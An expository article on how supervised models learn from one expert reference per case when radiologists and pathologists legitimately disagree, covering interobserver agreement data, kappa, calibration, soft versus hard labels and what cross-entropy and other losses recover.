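# Training on a single expert reference when experts legitimately disagree

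## The problem and the terms it needs

A supervised machine-learning model learns from pairs of an input and the output it should produce. In medicine, an expert usually provides the output, and most training sets have one expert's output per input. This causes no problem when any qualified expert would have given the same output. But often another expert would have given a different output without being wrong, and then it is unclear what the model learns from the pair, or what it should learn.

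Suppose six in ten qualified radiologists would report pneumonia on a chest film with a faint shadow at the base of one lung, and four would not. A hospital archive holds 1,000 such films, each read once by one radiologist. If the films were assigned at random, about 600 reports list pneumonia and about 400 do not. Nobody has made a mistake, and no film has conflicting reports. A developer who trains a model on the archive has 1,000 similar films with two different answers and no record of why the answers differ.

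Archives hold one report per study because a patient needs only one. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released 227,835 imaging studies from one Boston hospital in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*. Radiologists wrote the reports during routine care, according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Some hospitals ask for a second reading. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) cites a survey in which Norwegian radiologists put the share of studies read twice at 33%. But in the forms of peer double reading that the review lists under clinical practice, the two radiologists either read together or the second knows the first one's report, so the archive does not gain an independent opinion.

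Developers could pay for more opinions, at a price. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, call qualified annotation exorbitantly expensive in many cases, and observe that projects which label images afresh generally engage a single reader too. For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues collected new readings of chest films that took 6.9 minutes each on average. At that pace one extra reading of every study in MIMIC-CXR would take about 26,000 hours, or thirteen years of one radiologist's full-time work. (Their radiologists also explained their reasoning aloud, so a plain second reading would go faster.)

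Supervised fine-tuning of language models has the same form. At this stage of training, a developer collects prompts, obtains one good written answer to each, and adjusts the model until it writes similar answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the adjustment raises the probability the model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word) that the expert wrote. Other answers the expert might have written play no part, although a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions, as Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Preference datasets, in which annotators choose the better of two answers, have a similar limitation. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public ones record either one annotator's choice or one consensus label for each pair.

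### The terms, worked on the pneumonia films

The *reference* is the expert output paired with an input and used as the training target or as the answer for scoring. Each of the 1,000 films has one reference, which is "pneumonia" for about 600 films and "no pneumonia" for about 400.

The *expert distribution*, written p(y|x), is the share of qualified experts who would give output y for input x. For every film of this type, p(pneumonia|x) = 0.6 and p(no pneumonia|x) = 0.4. These are shares of radiologists, so the share of patients who have pneumonia could be 30% or 80% without changing them. The references reproduce the expert distribution only if each film's reader is effectively a random draw from the pool. Suppose the radiologists who would not report pneumonia cover the night shift, and the night shift reads 70% of these films. Then only 300 references will be "pneumonia", rather than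 the 600 expected from the expert distribution.

A *hard label* names one answer. Written as probabilities, with pneumonia first, it is (1, 0) if the radiologist who read the film reported pneumonia and (0, 1) if not. A *soft label* gives a probability to each answer, and here (0.6, 0.4) matches the expert distribution. A single reading cannot supply this soft label, and five readings of a film approximate it only roughly, since they split exactly three to two in favour of pneumonia 35% of the time (10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.35). *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) also uses the common term *gold label* for a single answer that a project treats as the true one.

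The *acceptable set* contains every output that would count as correct for an input. Joshi and colleagues define it as all y with r(x, y) = 1, where the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If both reports on a disputed film are defensible, its acceptable set has two members. The reference is then a *demonstration*, meaning it shows one member of the set without showing what other outputs are acceptable. The set does not depend on how popular each answer is, so it would be the same whether experts split 60:40 or 80:20.

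*Kappa* measures agreement between readers, the experts who interpret an image or slide, after correcting for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists, drawn at random for each film, read the disputed films. Both report pneumonia on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them and neither does on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they agree on 52%. Chance agreement, which is calculated from the overall rates of the two answers, is also 52%, so kappa is 0. This result depends heavily on the choice of films. Suppose the set instead contains 50 disputed films, 20 that every radiologist would call pneumonia and 30 that every radiologist would call clear. Observed agreement rises to (50 × 0.52 + 50) / 100 = 0.76. Half of all readings now report pneumonia, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52, even though the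 radiologists' opinions have not changed. A published kappa, such as the 0.30 that Sharma and colleagues measured for pneumonia, therefore reflects the particular cases as well as the people who read them.

A model has good *calibration* when the probabilities it states match the frequencies observed. On the disputed films, a model that gives pneumonia a probability of 0.6 is calibrated, because 600 of 1,000 references report it, and a model that gives it 0.9 is overconfident by 0.3. These results depend on which frequencies the scorer uses. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) examines the common practice of replacing the experts' answers with the majority answer before scoring. The majority answer on every disputed film is pneumonia, so the model that states 0.6 is scored as right 1,000 times out of 1,000 at an average confidence of 0.6. The usual calculation gives it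 an error of 0.4, although it matches the expert distribution exactly, and gives the model that states 0.9 an error of only 0.1.

### When a difference is legitimate

*Legitimate disagreement* is a difference between qualified experts that remains when they have the same information and none has made a slip. For example, two radiologists may see the same shadow on a film and know the same history, yet one judges it an infection and the other a patch of collapsed lung. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes radiology reports as opinions based on weighing evidence, and holds that many supposed errors are reasonable differences between conscientious practitioners. Brady reports that interpretive error is commonly defined as a reading that departs substantially from the consensus of one's peers. By that standard, neither report on the pneumonia films is an error, because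 a 60:40 split is hardly a consensus, though the minority report probably would be an error if the split were 98:2. The definition doesn't specify how large the majority must be, and Brady concedes that it is loose.

Sometimes an image is not enough to determine a patient's pathology. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (Äijö, Elgort and colleagues, 2024) says the true state of the pathology may be indeterminate or unknown for reasons that include pathology that is not clearly visible, borderline severity and variable nomenclature.

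A slip, unlike a legitimate disagreement, is a mistake that nobody would defend as a rival opinion. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes one in the case of a 48-year-old man who had fallen two metres. The on-call radiologist reported one displaced fracture in a neck vertebra but missed another in the same vertebra, which emergency physicians learned of after a second review of the scan. This kind of miss, in which the reader finds one abnormality and stops looking, is called satisfaction of search. It accounts for 22% of the 1,269 errors in a classification that Brady reproduces.

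One way to detect a slip is to ask whether the person who made it would take it back. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this on language data in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. The procedure could also be used in medicine, but we can infer little about the size of the drop there, since most of the annotators were master's students and the pairs came from a collection selected because earlier annotators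 had disagreed about them.

Hindsight would complicate this in radiology. Brady cites a review of old mammograms from patients whose breast cancer came to light later. Reviewers who read them blind found evidence of cancer on 41% of the films, compared with 75% for reviewers who knew of the later findings. A radiologist who concedes a miss after hearing the diagnosis may therefore be conceding too much. The theory is of little help here, and *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls for more work on what distinguishes an error from a hard case.

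Two experts may also differ because one has less information about the patient. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) summarises an experiment in which radiologists wrote 100 reports on CT scans knowing only each patient's name, age and sex, then changed 19 of them after seeing the clinician's request. In another experiment, four readers read 50 equivocal chest films of children twice, with a different clinical history each time. On the normal films, they picked out significantly more features when the history pointed to bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways.

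Missing information can produce the same split in reports as legitimate disagreement. Suppose every radiologist who knows the patient has a fever reports pneumonia, every radiologist who doesn't know omits pneumonia, and the radiologist knows about the fever in 60% of cases. The archive again holds 600 reports with pneumonia and 400 without, but none of the split comes from legitimate disagreement. If a developer could recover what each radiologist knew and give it to the model, the split would disappear.

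Finally, reports can differ in wording while the findings are the same. In an example from *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026), one radiologist writes "cardiomegaly" and another writes "enlarged cardiac silhouette". The paper counts two reports as equivalent if a treating physician who read either one would identify the same findings and reach the same clinical decisions. Most pairs are easy to judge this way, but omissions are harder. Radiologists usually document only what bears on the immediate clinical question, as Kulkarni and colleagues note, so when a report doesn't mention pneumonia, the radiologist may have judged that there was none, or may have seen a doubtful shadow and decided not to mention it.

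Wording matters for a model that writes text because each phrasing is a separate output with its own share of p(y|x). Suppose the six radiologists who would report pneumonia divide equally among three phrasings, while the other four all use the same stock sentence. Each pneumonia text then has a share of 0.2 and the stock sentence has 0.4, so the most common report on these films expresses the minority's opinion.

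### Five answers to what the model should learn

Suppose the 1,000 films still divide 60:40 after we remove the slips, the gaps in information and the differences of wording. The question of what a model should learn from them has five main answers.

1. It should learn the truth behind the noise: each patient either has pneumonia or does not, and the references are imperfect readings of that fact.
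2. It should learn an agreed answer, which the radiologists reach through *adjudication*, discussing or reviewing a disputed film until they record one result.
3. It should learn the spread of opinion, and put pneumonia at 0.6.
4. It should learn each expert's judgment separately, so that it can predict which radiologists would report pneumonia on a given film and which would not.
5. It should learn to give any acceptable answer, and if both reports are in the acceptable set, either will do.

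## How far radiologists and pathologists disagree, and why

The 60:40 split on the pneumonia films was an example, and actual disagreement depends heavily on what the expert is looking for. Two radiologists reading the same film seldom disagree about a pneumothorax (air around the lung), but when one reports pneumonia, the other usually does not.

### Chest films

Both results come from CheXthought, the collection of new chest-film readings. Sharma and colleagues recruited 501 radiologists and trainees, including 222 staff radiologists, in 71 countries and assigned them films at random from a set of 50,312. The readers reasoned aloud while tracing with a cursor the areas they were looking at. The researchers then recorded which of 14 standard findings each reader called present. The agreement figures are based on 22,712 films with between 2 and 36 readings each and 47,297 readings in all,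 so at least nine in ten films had exactly two.

The table gives kappa between the new readers for each finding. It also shows how often a new reading repeated a finding from the original hospital report and, for nine findings, the paper's disagreement rate on a separate set of 300 test films.

| Finding | Kappa between new readers | New readings that repeated the original report's finding | Disagreement rate, 300 test films |
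|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 55.4% | 37.6% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.90 | 82.5% | 29.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.89 | 74.1% | 29.1% |
| Support devices | 0.78 | 79.0% | – |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.71 | 64.5% | 35.1% |
| No finding | 0.71 | 40.4% | 26.4% |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 46.8% | – |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | 50.1% | 30.8% |
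| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.61 | 41.9% | 32.7% |
| Lung lesion | 0.60 | 30.0% | – |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 70.9% | 32.5% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.36 | 35.0% | – |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37.4% | 32.6% |
| Pleural other | 0.23 | 20.2% | – |

Kappas are easier to understand as rates of disagreement. Readers mentioned pneumothorax in about 1.8% of all readings and pneumonia in about 1.2%. At those rates, a kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax means that when at least one of two readers reports it, only one of them does about 15% of the time. For pneumonia, with a kappa of 0.30, the figure is about 82%.

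The true agreement may be somewhat lower, because the readings were not fully independent. The software let readers open the original report after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes, so many readers could have checked their opinion against the same report before they finished. They clearly didn't simply copy it, because the third column of the table is not close to 100%.

That column matters because developers would normally train on the original report. The new readers also reported 82.5% of the effusions in the original reports but only 37.4% of the pneumonias. They agreed almost perfectly with each other on pneumothorax, yet reported it in only 55.4% of the cases where the original report did. The first radiologist may have had a side view or older films that the new readers lacked. Errors in converting the report's text into labels could also contribute. The paper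 does not separate these explanations.

Seniority had a modest effect on how much readers agreed with one another. Kappa across all findings was 0.68 among second-year residents and 0.79 among staff radiologists, with the other groups in between. A second analysis in the paper, which compares training levels in pairs, puts agreement within those two groups at 0.50 and 0.74, so the effect may be larger than the first figures suggest. But staff radiologists, the most senior group, matched the original reports least often, at 61.4%, while fellows matched them most often, at 71.2%.

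Kappa varies widely between findings, and Sharma and colleagues infer that unclear category definitions cause more disagreement than rarity does. The correction for chance can lower kappa when a finding is rare and nearly every reading is negative, but fractures, lung lesions and "pleural other" are all rare in their data and have kappas of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.23. "Pleural other" covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lung's lining, and readers tend to name the specific abnormality instead of the category.

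There is good evidence that rarity doesn't explain why agreement varies between findings, since pneumothorax and pneumonia are about equally rare but have kappas at opposite ends of the table. The evidence that clear definitions improve agreement is weaker, because the findings with clear definitions are also easy to see. A fracture, for example, is a visible break in a line of bone. To separate the effect of definitions from that of visibility, someone would have to change a definition and measure agreement again on the same films.

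"Unclear definitions" also covers two different problems. The first is wording. The paper's list of phrases assigns only "pleural thickening" to "pleural other", so a reader who says "thickening" and one who says "plaque" may be counted as disagreeing when they have seen the same thing. The second is a difference in interpretation, as with pneumonia. "Consolidation" describes a shadow, while "pneumonia" also names its cause, which often can't be determined from the film alone.

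In CheXthought, hedged wording in a single radiologist's reading is a poor way to identify disputed cases. Readers hedged in 74.4% of the readings that mentioned pleural effusion, where they nearly always agreed, but in only 49.7% of those that mentioned an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest), where kappa was 0.36.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to predict from the film alone how much readers would disagree. On the 300 test films, the observed disagreement averaged 31.8% and the predictions averaged 36.0%, which they describe as closely aligned. Matching averages are weak evidence that the model can tell a disputed film from a clear one, because a model that predicted 31.8% for every film would also match the average. The paper reports no results for individual films, and its averages by finding are not encouraging. Readers disagreed least about whether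 a film was normal (26.4%), but the model predicted the most disagreement there (39.2%). Over the nine findings, the model's predictions were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting 31.8% every time would have been off by 2.5.

There is also a problem with the observed rates. For two readers, the definition of kappa gives:

disagreement = (1 − kappa) × (1 − chance agreement)

When there are only two possible answers, chance agreement is at least 0.5. A kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax therefore allows disagreement on at most 0.08 × 0.5 = 4% of films, yet the paper reports 37.6%, the highest rate of the nine. The figures for effusion and cardiomegaly are inconsistent in the same way. An unusually hard set of test films could explain some of the gap, but even among films where at least one of two readers reported a pneumothorax, the expected rate is only the 15% calculated above.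 The 37.6% therefore cannot be the rate at which these radiologists disagreed about pneumothorax itself. It may instead describe disagreement about all findings on films that show a pneumothorax, since the paper mentions combining rates "across all findings per image".

### Pathology slides

Doctors usually treat a pathologist's diagnosis of a tissue sample as definitive, and pathologists do agree well on the least and most serious diagnoses. Breast biopsies range from benign tissue, through atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, in which the cancer cells are still confined to the ducts), to invasive cancer. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 biopsies from one slide per case. Three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case. At least nine months later, 49 of the 115 pathologists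 read their 60 slides again.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists matched the specialists | Different pathologists agreed | Same pathologist agreed with own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Working separately, the three specialists all gave the same diagnosis on 75% of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion. In 17 of the 240 cases, they disagreed at first and then settled on a diagnosis other than the one the participants gave most often. There was no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did.

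These figures exaggerate how often a typical patient's diagnosis is in dispute, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4–10% of biopsies in practice. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, pathologists would disagree with a reference diagnosis on about 8% of single slides. When a pathologist diagnoses atypia, however, the reference diagnosis would be less serious in 53.6% of cases and more serious in 8.6%, so fewer than four in ten atypia diagnoses would match the reference.

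Even specialists disagree on difficult slides. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 expert breast pathologists from the UK and Ireland assessed ten such slides for atypia. Kappa was 0.22, and on two slides they split seven to six. Nine to eleven of them then discussed the same slides at two meetings. Afterwards they were unanimous on four slides, up from two, and still divided on the other six. On one slide, the vote changed from 10–3 in favour of atypia to 6–3 against, so at least three experts changed their minds.

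Pathologists also disagree when grading prostate cancer. They use the Gleason scale, which classifies tumours by their growth patterns, and in practice they use only patterns 3, 4 and 5. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* describes agreement as mostly fair to moderate, which usually means a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6. The annotators in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* could see a grade that other pathologists had already given, which probably raised agreement. Even so, kappa ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 across groups. When annotators departed from the earlier grade, they mostly did so at the boundary between patterns 3 and 4 or between 4 and 5. For DCIS grading, *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label* cites a review of 12 studies in which kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 and was mostly below 0.60.

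In all of these examples, tissue becomes abnormal by degrees, but the grading system has to divide it into categories. Two pathologists can see the same features in a borderline case and grade it differently. Atypia is a middle category with borderline cases at both ends, which helps explain why pathologists agree on it so much less often than on benign tissue or invasive cancer.

Experts also agree less when they have to make finer distinctions. Lomans, Angerilli and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, asked five pathologists to mark every tumour cell on 19 images of a hereditary stomach cancer and sort the cells into three types. They compared each pair of pathologists with an F1 score, which is twice the number of matching cells divided by the sum of their two cell counts. The mean was 0.74 for finding any tumour cell, but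 only 0.42 when the type also had to match. Agreement varied widely by type, from 0.70 for typical signet ring cells (the characteristic cells of this cancer) to 0.34 for atypical ones and 0.23 for the remaining tumour cells.

Lomans and colleagues point out that pathologists normally judge a lesion as a whole rather than classify individual cells. A developer who wants a label for every cell is therefore asking for judgments that pathologists rarely make at work, and one pathologist's labels will poorly predict another's.

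### Strictness, particular cases and the day of the reading

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, sorts these differences into three kinds. Some experts are stricter than others on every case, which the book calls level noise. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gives the example of people who rate staff more generously than their colleagues do. Experts who are equally strict on average may still differ on particular cases, which is pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation within one person. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The book uses "noise" for any unwanted variation in judgment, so the term is broader than label noise, which assumes that each case has a true label.

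van Assen, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, found differences in all three places. Six experienced radiologists graded 1,208 films of COVID-19 patients as normal, mild, moderate or severe. All six gave the same grade on only 18% of the films, although most of the other differences were of a single grade. Two of the radiologists tended to grade higher than their colleagues and two tended to grade lower, which is a difference in strictness. The kind of case mattered too: all six agreed on 44 of the 142 films with a median grade of normal, but on only 13 of the 305 with a median grade of moderate. (That alone does not establish pattern noise, since moderate films could be hard for everyone in the same way.) Finally, one radiologist graded every film again four months later and gave the same grade on 69% of them.

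Much of the apparent disagreement between experts would appear even if one person had done all the reading, because each expert's own readings vary. On a measure of how similarly two sets of grades rank the films, the radiologist's two readings scored 0.77, close to the top of the 0.67 to 0.78 range for pairs of different radiologists. The breast pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading on 53% of atypia cases, only ten percentage points more than different pathologists agreed with each other.

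Some tasks are far more repeatable. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists learned to score PD-L1, a protein on lung tumours that helps doctors choose a treatment. When they judged the same samples twice, they repeated their own result 95.9% of the time at the 1% cutoff and 91.4% of the time at the 50% cutoff. Their recent training and the numerical cutoffs probably helped. They also gave the second score a day after the first and may have remembered some of the samples, which limits the comparison with atypia.

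One expert's change of mind is not a legitimate disagreement, since no second expert is involved. Kahneman would agree that such a change is a fault if the expert has learned nothing new. The Conversation reports an example that he classes as noise, in which a fingerprint analyst who sees only the print calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. But a pathologist who diagnoses atypia in March and benign tissue in December from the same slide may not have been wrong either time. If the slide is truly borderline, both diagnoses may be defensible, and a colleague who gave the other one would be disagreeing legitimately.

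Experts can legitimately differ in strictness when the rules don't fix the threshold. One radiologist may report faint shadows because a missed pneumonia is dangerous, while another leaves them out because unnecessary antibiotics also do harm. The COVID-19 study left much less room for legitimate differences because its instructions defined a moderate case as one with roughly 25% to 50% of the worse lung affected, and the readers had example films for every grade. A radiologist who consistently grades too high under that rule is mostly misjudging the affected area, and could correct this with practice.

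Disagreements over particular cases are the most likely to be legitimate. The experts who remained divided over the columnar cell slides had all seen the same images and heard each other's arguments, so missing information or a simple oversight is an unlikely explanation. But uneven skill and uneven care also produce disagreements of this kind, and CheXthought contains a hint of uneven care. Readers who traced a wide search across the film matched the original report 78.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for those who kept to a narrow central area. The original report is only one person's opinion, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that some of the narrow searchers missed things they would have reported if they had looked.

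## What a model fits when each case carries one opinion

A model trained on one radiologist's opinion per film can still learn how often radiologists disagree, because the training set contains many similar films with different answers. How closely the model matches the experts depends partly on the loss the developer chooses and partly on things the developer may not control, such as which radiologist read which film.

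### From single labels to the expert distribution

Suppose the model gives every disputed film a probability q of pneumonia. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. A film with the reference "pneumonia" therefore adds −log q to the total, and a film with "no pneumonia" adds −log(1 − q). Since 600 of the 1,000 references are "pneumonia", the average is:

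average loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.984 at q = 0.9, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.673 at q = 0.6. The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, the only point where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. The model therefore does best by outputting the share of radiologists who would report pneumonia, even though no single reference contains that number.

The same argument works for any number of possible answers. If each reference y is a random draw from the expert distribution p, the expected loss is:

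E[−log q(y)] = −Σ p(k) log q(k) = H(p, q)

The sum runs over the possible answers k, and H(p, q) is the cross-entropy between the experts' distribution and the model's. It has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the expert distribution p, grows with the experts' disagreement and does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the experts'. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the expected loss is lowest there.

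Training approaches this point through many small corrections. A network computes a raw score for each answer, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on each logit is the model's probability for that answer minus the label, which is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the others. Training moves each score against its gradient.

Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. A "pneumonia" reference produces a gradient of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which raises the score slightly, while a "no pneumonia" reference produces a gradient of 0.9, which lowers it nine times as much. The average gradient is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3, which equals q − p (0.9 − 0.6), so the probability falls. At q = 0.6, individual films still move the score up or down, but the average gradient is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

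A soft label of (0.6, 0.4) on every film would give the gradient q − p each time, while a sampled hard label gives it only on average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the two have the same expected loss, and derive the noise that sampling adds, which increases the average squared size of the gradient by 1 − Σ p(k)². The increase is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48 for the pneumonia films and zero for a film on which every expert agrees, so single labels make training noisier only where experts differ.

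### Losses that recover something else

Some models output a single number, such as the width of a lung nodule, instead of a probability for each answer. The loss determines which summary of the experts' answers the model learns. For example, six in ten radiologists might measure a nodule at 8 mm because they count only its dense centre, while the other four measure it at 14 mm because they include the hazy rim.

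| Training or decision rule | What it recovers | Result for this nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 10.4 mm |
| Absolute error | Median | 8 mm |
| Choosing the top answer | Mode | 8 mm |

If 60% of radiologists would write 8 mm and 40% would write 14 mm, the expected squared error of a prediction a is 0.6(a − 8)² + 0.4(a − 14)². This is smallest at the mean, a = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 14 = 10.4 mm. The expected absolute error is smallest at the median, 8 mm, because moving the prediction from 8 mm to 9 mm adds 0.6 to the error and subtracts only 0.4. The median is also the mode here, but the two can differ. If 40% of radiologists wrote 8 mm, 25% wrote 10 mm and 35% wrote 14 mm, the mode would be 8 mm, the median 10 mm and the mean 10.6 mm.

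No radiologist would write 10.4 mm for this nodule, because that is wider than its centre and narrower than the whole nodule. Averaging makes sense when everyone measures the same thing with small errors. In that case, a compromise between 10 mm and 11 mm would do no harm. Averaging goes wrong when experts measure in two different ways.

A developer can avoid the problem by treating the possible widths as separate answers and training with cross-entropy. The model would then give 8 mm a probability of 0.6 and 14 mm a probability of 0.4, and the developer could decide later how to turn them into one measurement. Choosing the top answer has its own cost, since it would produce "pneumonia" for all 1,000 disputed films and hide the minority opinion. (When experts make unrelated errors, it can also make a model more accurate than any of them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*,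 found with chess players.)

### When the model memorises the labels

The model settles at 0.6 only if it responds to the faint shadow that the 1,000 films share and ignores whatever makes each film unique, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. A model that can tell every film apart can cut its training loss from 0.673 to zero by giving each recorded answer a probability of 1. It would then have memorised 1,000 opinions without learning how often they differ. On a new film with the same shadow, it might give either answer with high confidence.

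The mathematics of the expected loss doesn't rule out memorising individual labels, because it assumes an unlimited supply of them. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption in their theory. A real archive has only one label per film, and a model that memorises those labels reaches the lowest possible training loss.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested how the form of the labels affects training on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted by many people into one of ten classes. They trained an image network from scratch on 80% of the photographs for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and compared its predicted probabilities on the rest with the annotators' answers. One version used the full distribution of answers as a soft label. Another used a single label per photograph, redrawn from that distribution at the start of every epoch. A third used the majority vote. The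 table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training labels | Loss against annotators' distribution | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 |
| Sampled labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 |

Soft and sampled labels performed almost identically, as the theory predicts, and the majority vote did much worse on everything except accuracy. However, none of the networks came close to reproducing the annotators' distribution. Because the annotators disagreed with one another, even a perfect match would have had a loss of about 0.15. The remaining 0.35 or so of the loss for soft and sampled labels comes from the difference between the network's predictions and the annotators' distribution. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two formats are equivalent than that either one recovers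 the expert distribution in practice.

The researchers also shuffled the label distributions among the photographs, which preserved the overall amount of disagreement but attached it to the wrong photographs. Accuracy fell to 12% and the loss rose to 2.30, the same as giving all ten classes equal probability. A model needs to learn which cases divide opinion, and it cannot learn this from overall rates of disagreement.

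In another experiment, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained the network with only a few votes per photograph. They compared soft labels calculated from those votes with hard labels supplied in two ways, either by drawing from the votes at random or by showing each vote in turn. The table shows the loss for each method, averaged over five runs.

| Votes per photograph | Soft labels | Random draws | Votes in turn |
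|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Hard labels scored better at every number of votes, and the gain tended to be larger for photographs whose few votes represented the full distribution poorly. The advantage is uncertain, because none of the individual comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and every method did worse with 50 votes than with 25, probably by chance. The smallest number of votes tested was five. With one vote per photograph, hard and soft labels would be identical, because the soft label would give that vote a probability of 1.

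In the closest test of a single fixed reference, the researchers redrew the sampled labels less often. The loss was 0.503 when they redrew every epoch, 0.546 every five epochs, 0.605 every ten and 0.669 every 50. At the longest interval, each photograph had only four labels in all of training. But the number of labels doesn't fully explain the higher loss, since networks with five votes per photograph and a fresh draw every epoch had a loss of 0.560. More likely, a network that sees the same label for 50 epochs has time to fit it before another label can offset it.

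An archive with one reference per case fixes its labels permanently, which extends the trend beyond what Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested, so the size of the resulting loss is unknown. It would also depend on how the model is trained. Their network went through 8,000 photographs 200 times, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, made only one pass over their data, which made memorising much harder. Those data included 405,972 examples of the impression, the part of a report that gives the radiologist's conclusions.

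How well a model fits disputed cases also depends on the fine-tuning method. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) tracked individual sentence pairs through five epochs of training. For each tracked pair, 100 annotators had labeled whether the second sentence followed from the first, and the models trained on the majority label. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, reduced the loss even on the most contested pairs. Under LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights, the loss on those pairs rose, by 0.17 in one configuration, while the loss on clear pairs generally fell.

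Full fine-tuning fitted the contested labels but made the model overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 0.12, where 0 means complete certainty, compared with 0.58 under LoRA. In one of Steele's two sets of sentence pairs, half the pairs had an annotator entropy between 0.4 and 0.7, and another quarter had 0.7 or more, so the annotators' average was at least about 0.37. If the models' averages refer to the same pairs, the fully tuned model was far more certain than the annotators as a group. The entropy figures for the predictions come from a single run of one model.

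When Steele trained with LoRA on the full distribution of 100 votes instead of the majority labels, the loss on contested pairs still rose, by 0.176 compared with 0.170 for the majority labels. He attributes the rise to LoRA's limited number of trainable weights. He never trained a model on one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, so the study doesn't directly measure memorisation of single opinions. But it suggests that a developer can't tell from the labels alone what a model has learned about disputed cases.

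### Who read which cases

So far, each reference has been a random draw from the pool of experts. In practice, some experts read more cases than others and may read different kinds of cases. The model then fits a mixture of their opinions:

p(y|x) = Σ P(e|x) p(y|x, e)

The sum is over the experts e, where P(e|x) is the probability that expert e read a case with input x, and p(y|x, e) is the probability that this expert gives output y. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and defines its ideal learner as the one that minimises cross-entropy against this mixture. If every expert is equally likely to read every case, the formula reduces to a plain average. If one radiologist reads 5,000 films a year and another reads 500, the busier one's opinion counts ten times as much.

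In the earlier night-shift example, the model would learn 0.3 instead of 0.6, because the radiologists who would not report pneumonia read most of the disputed films. No one could detect the difference from the archive unless it recorded who read each film.

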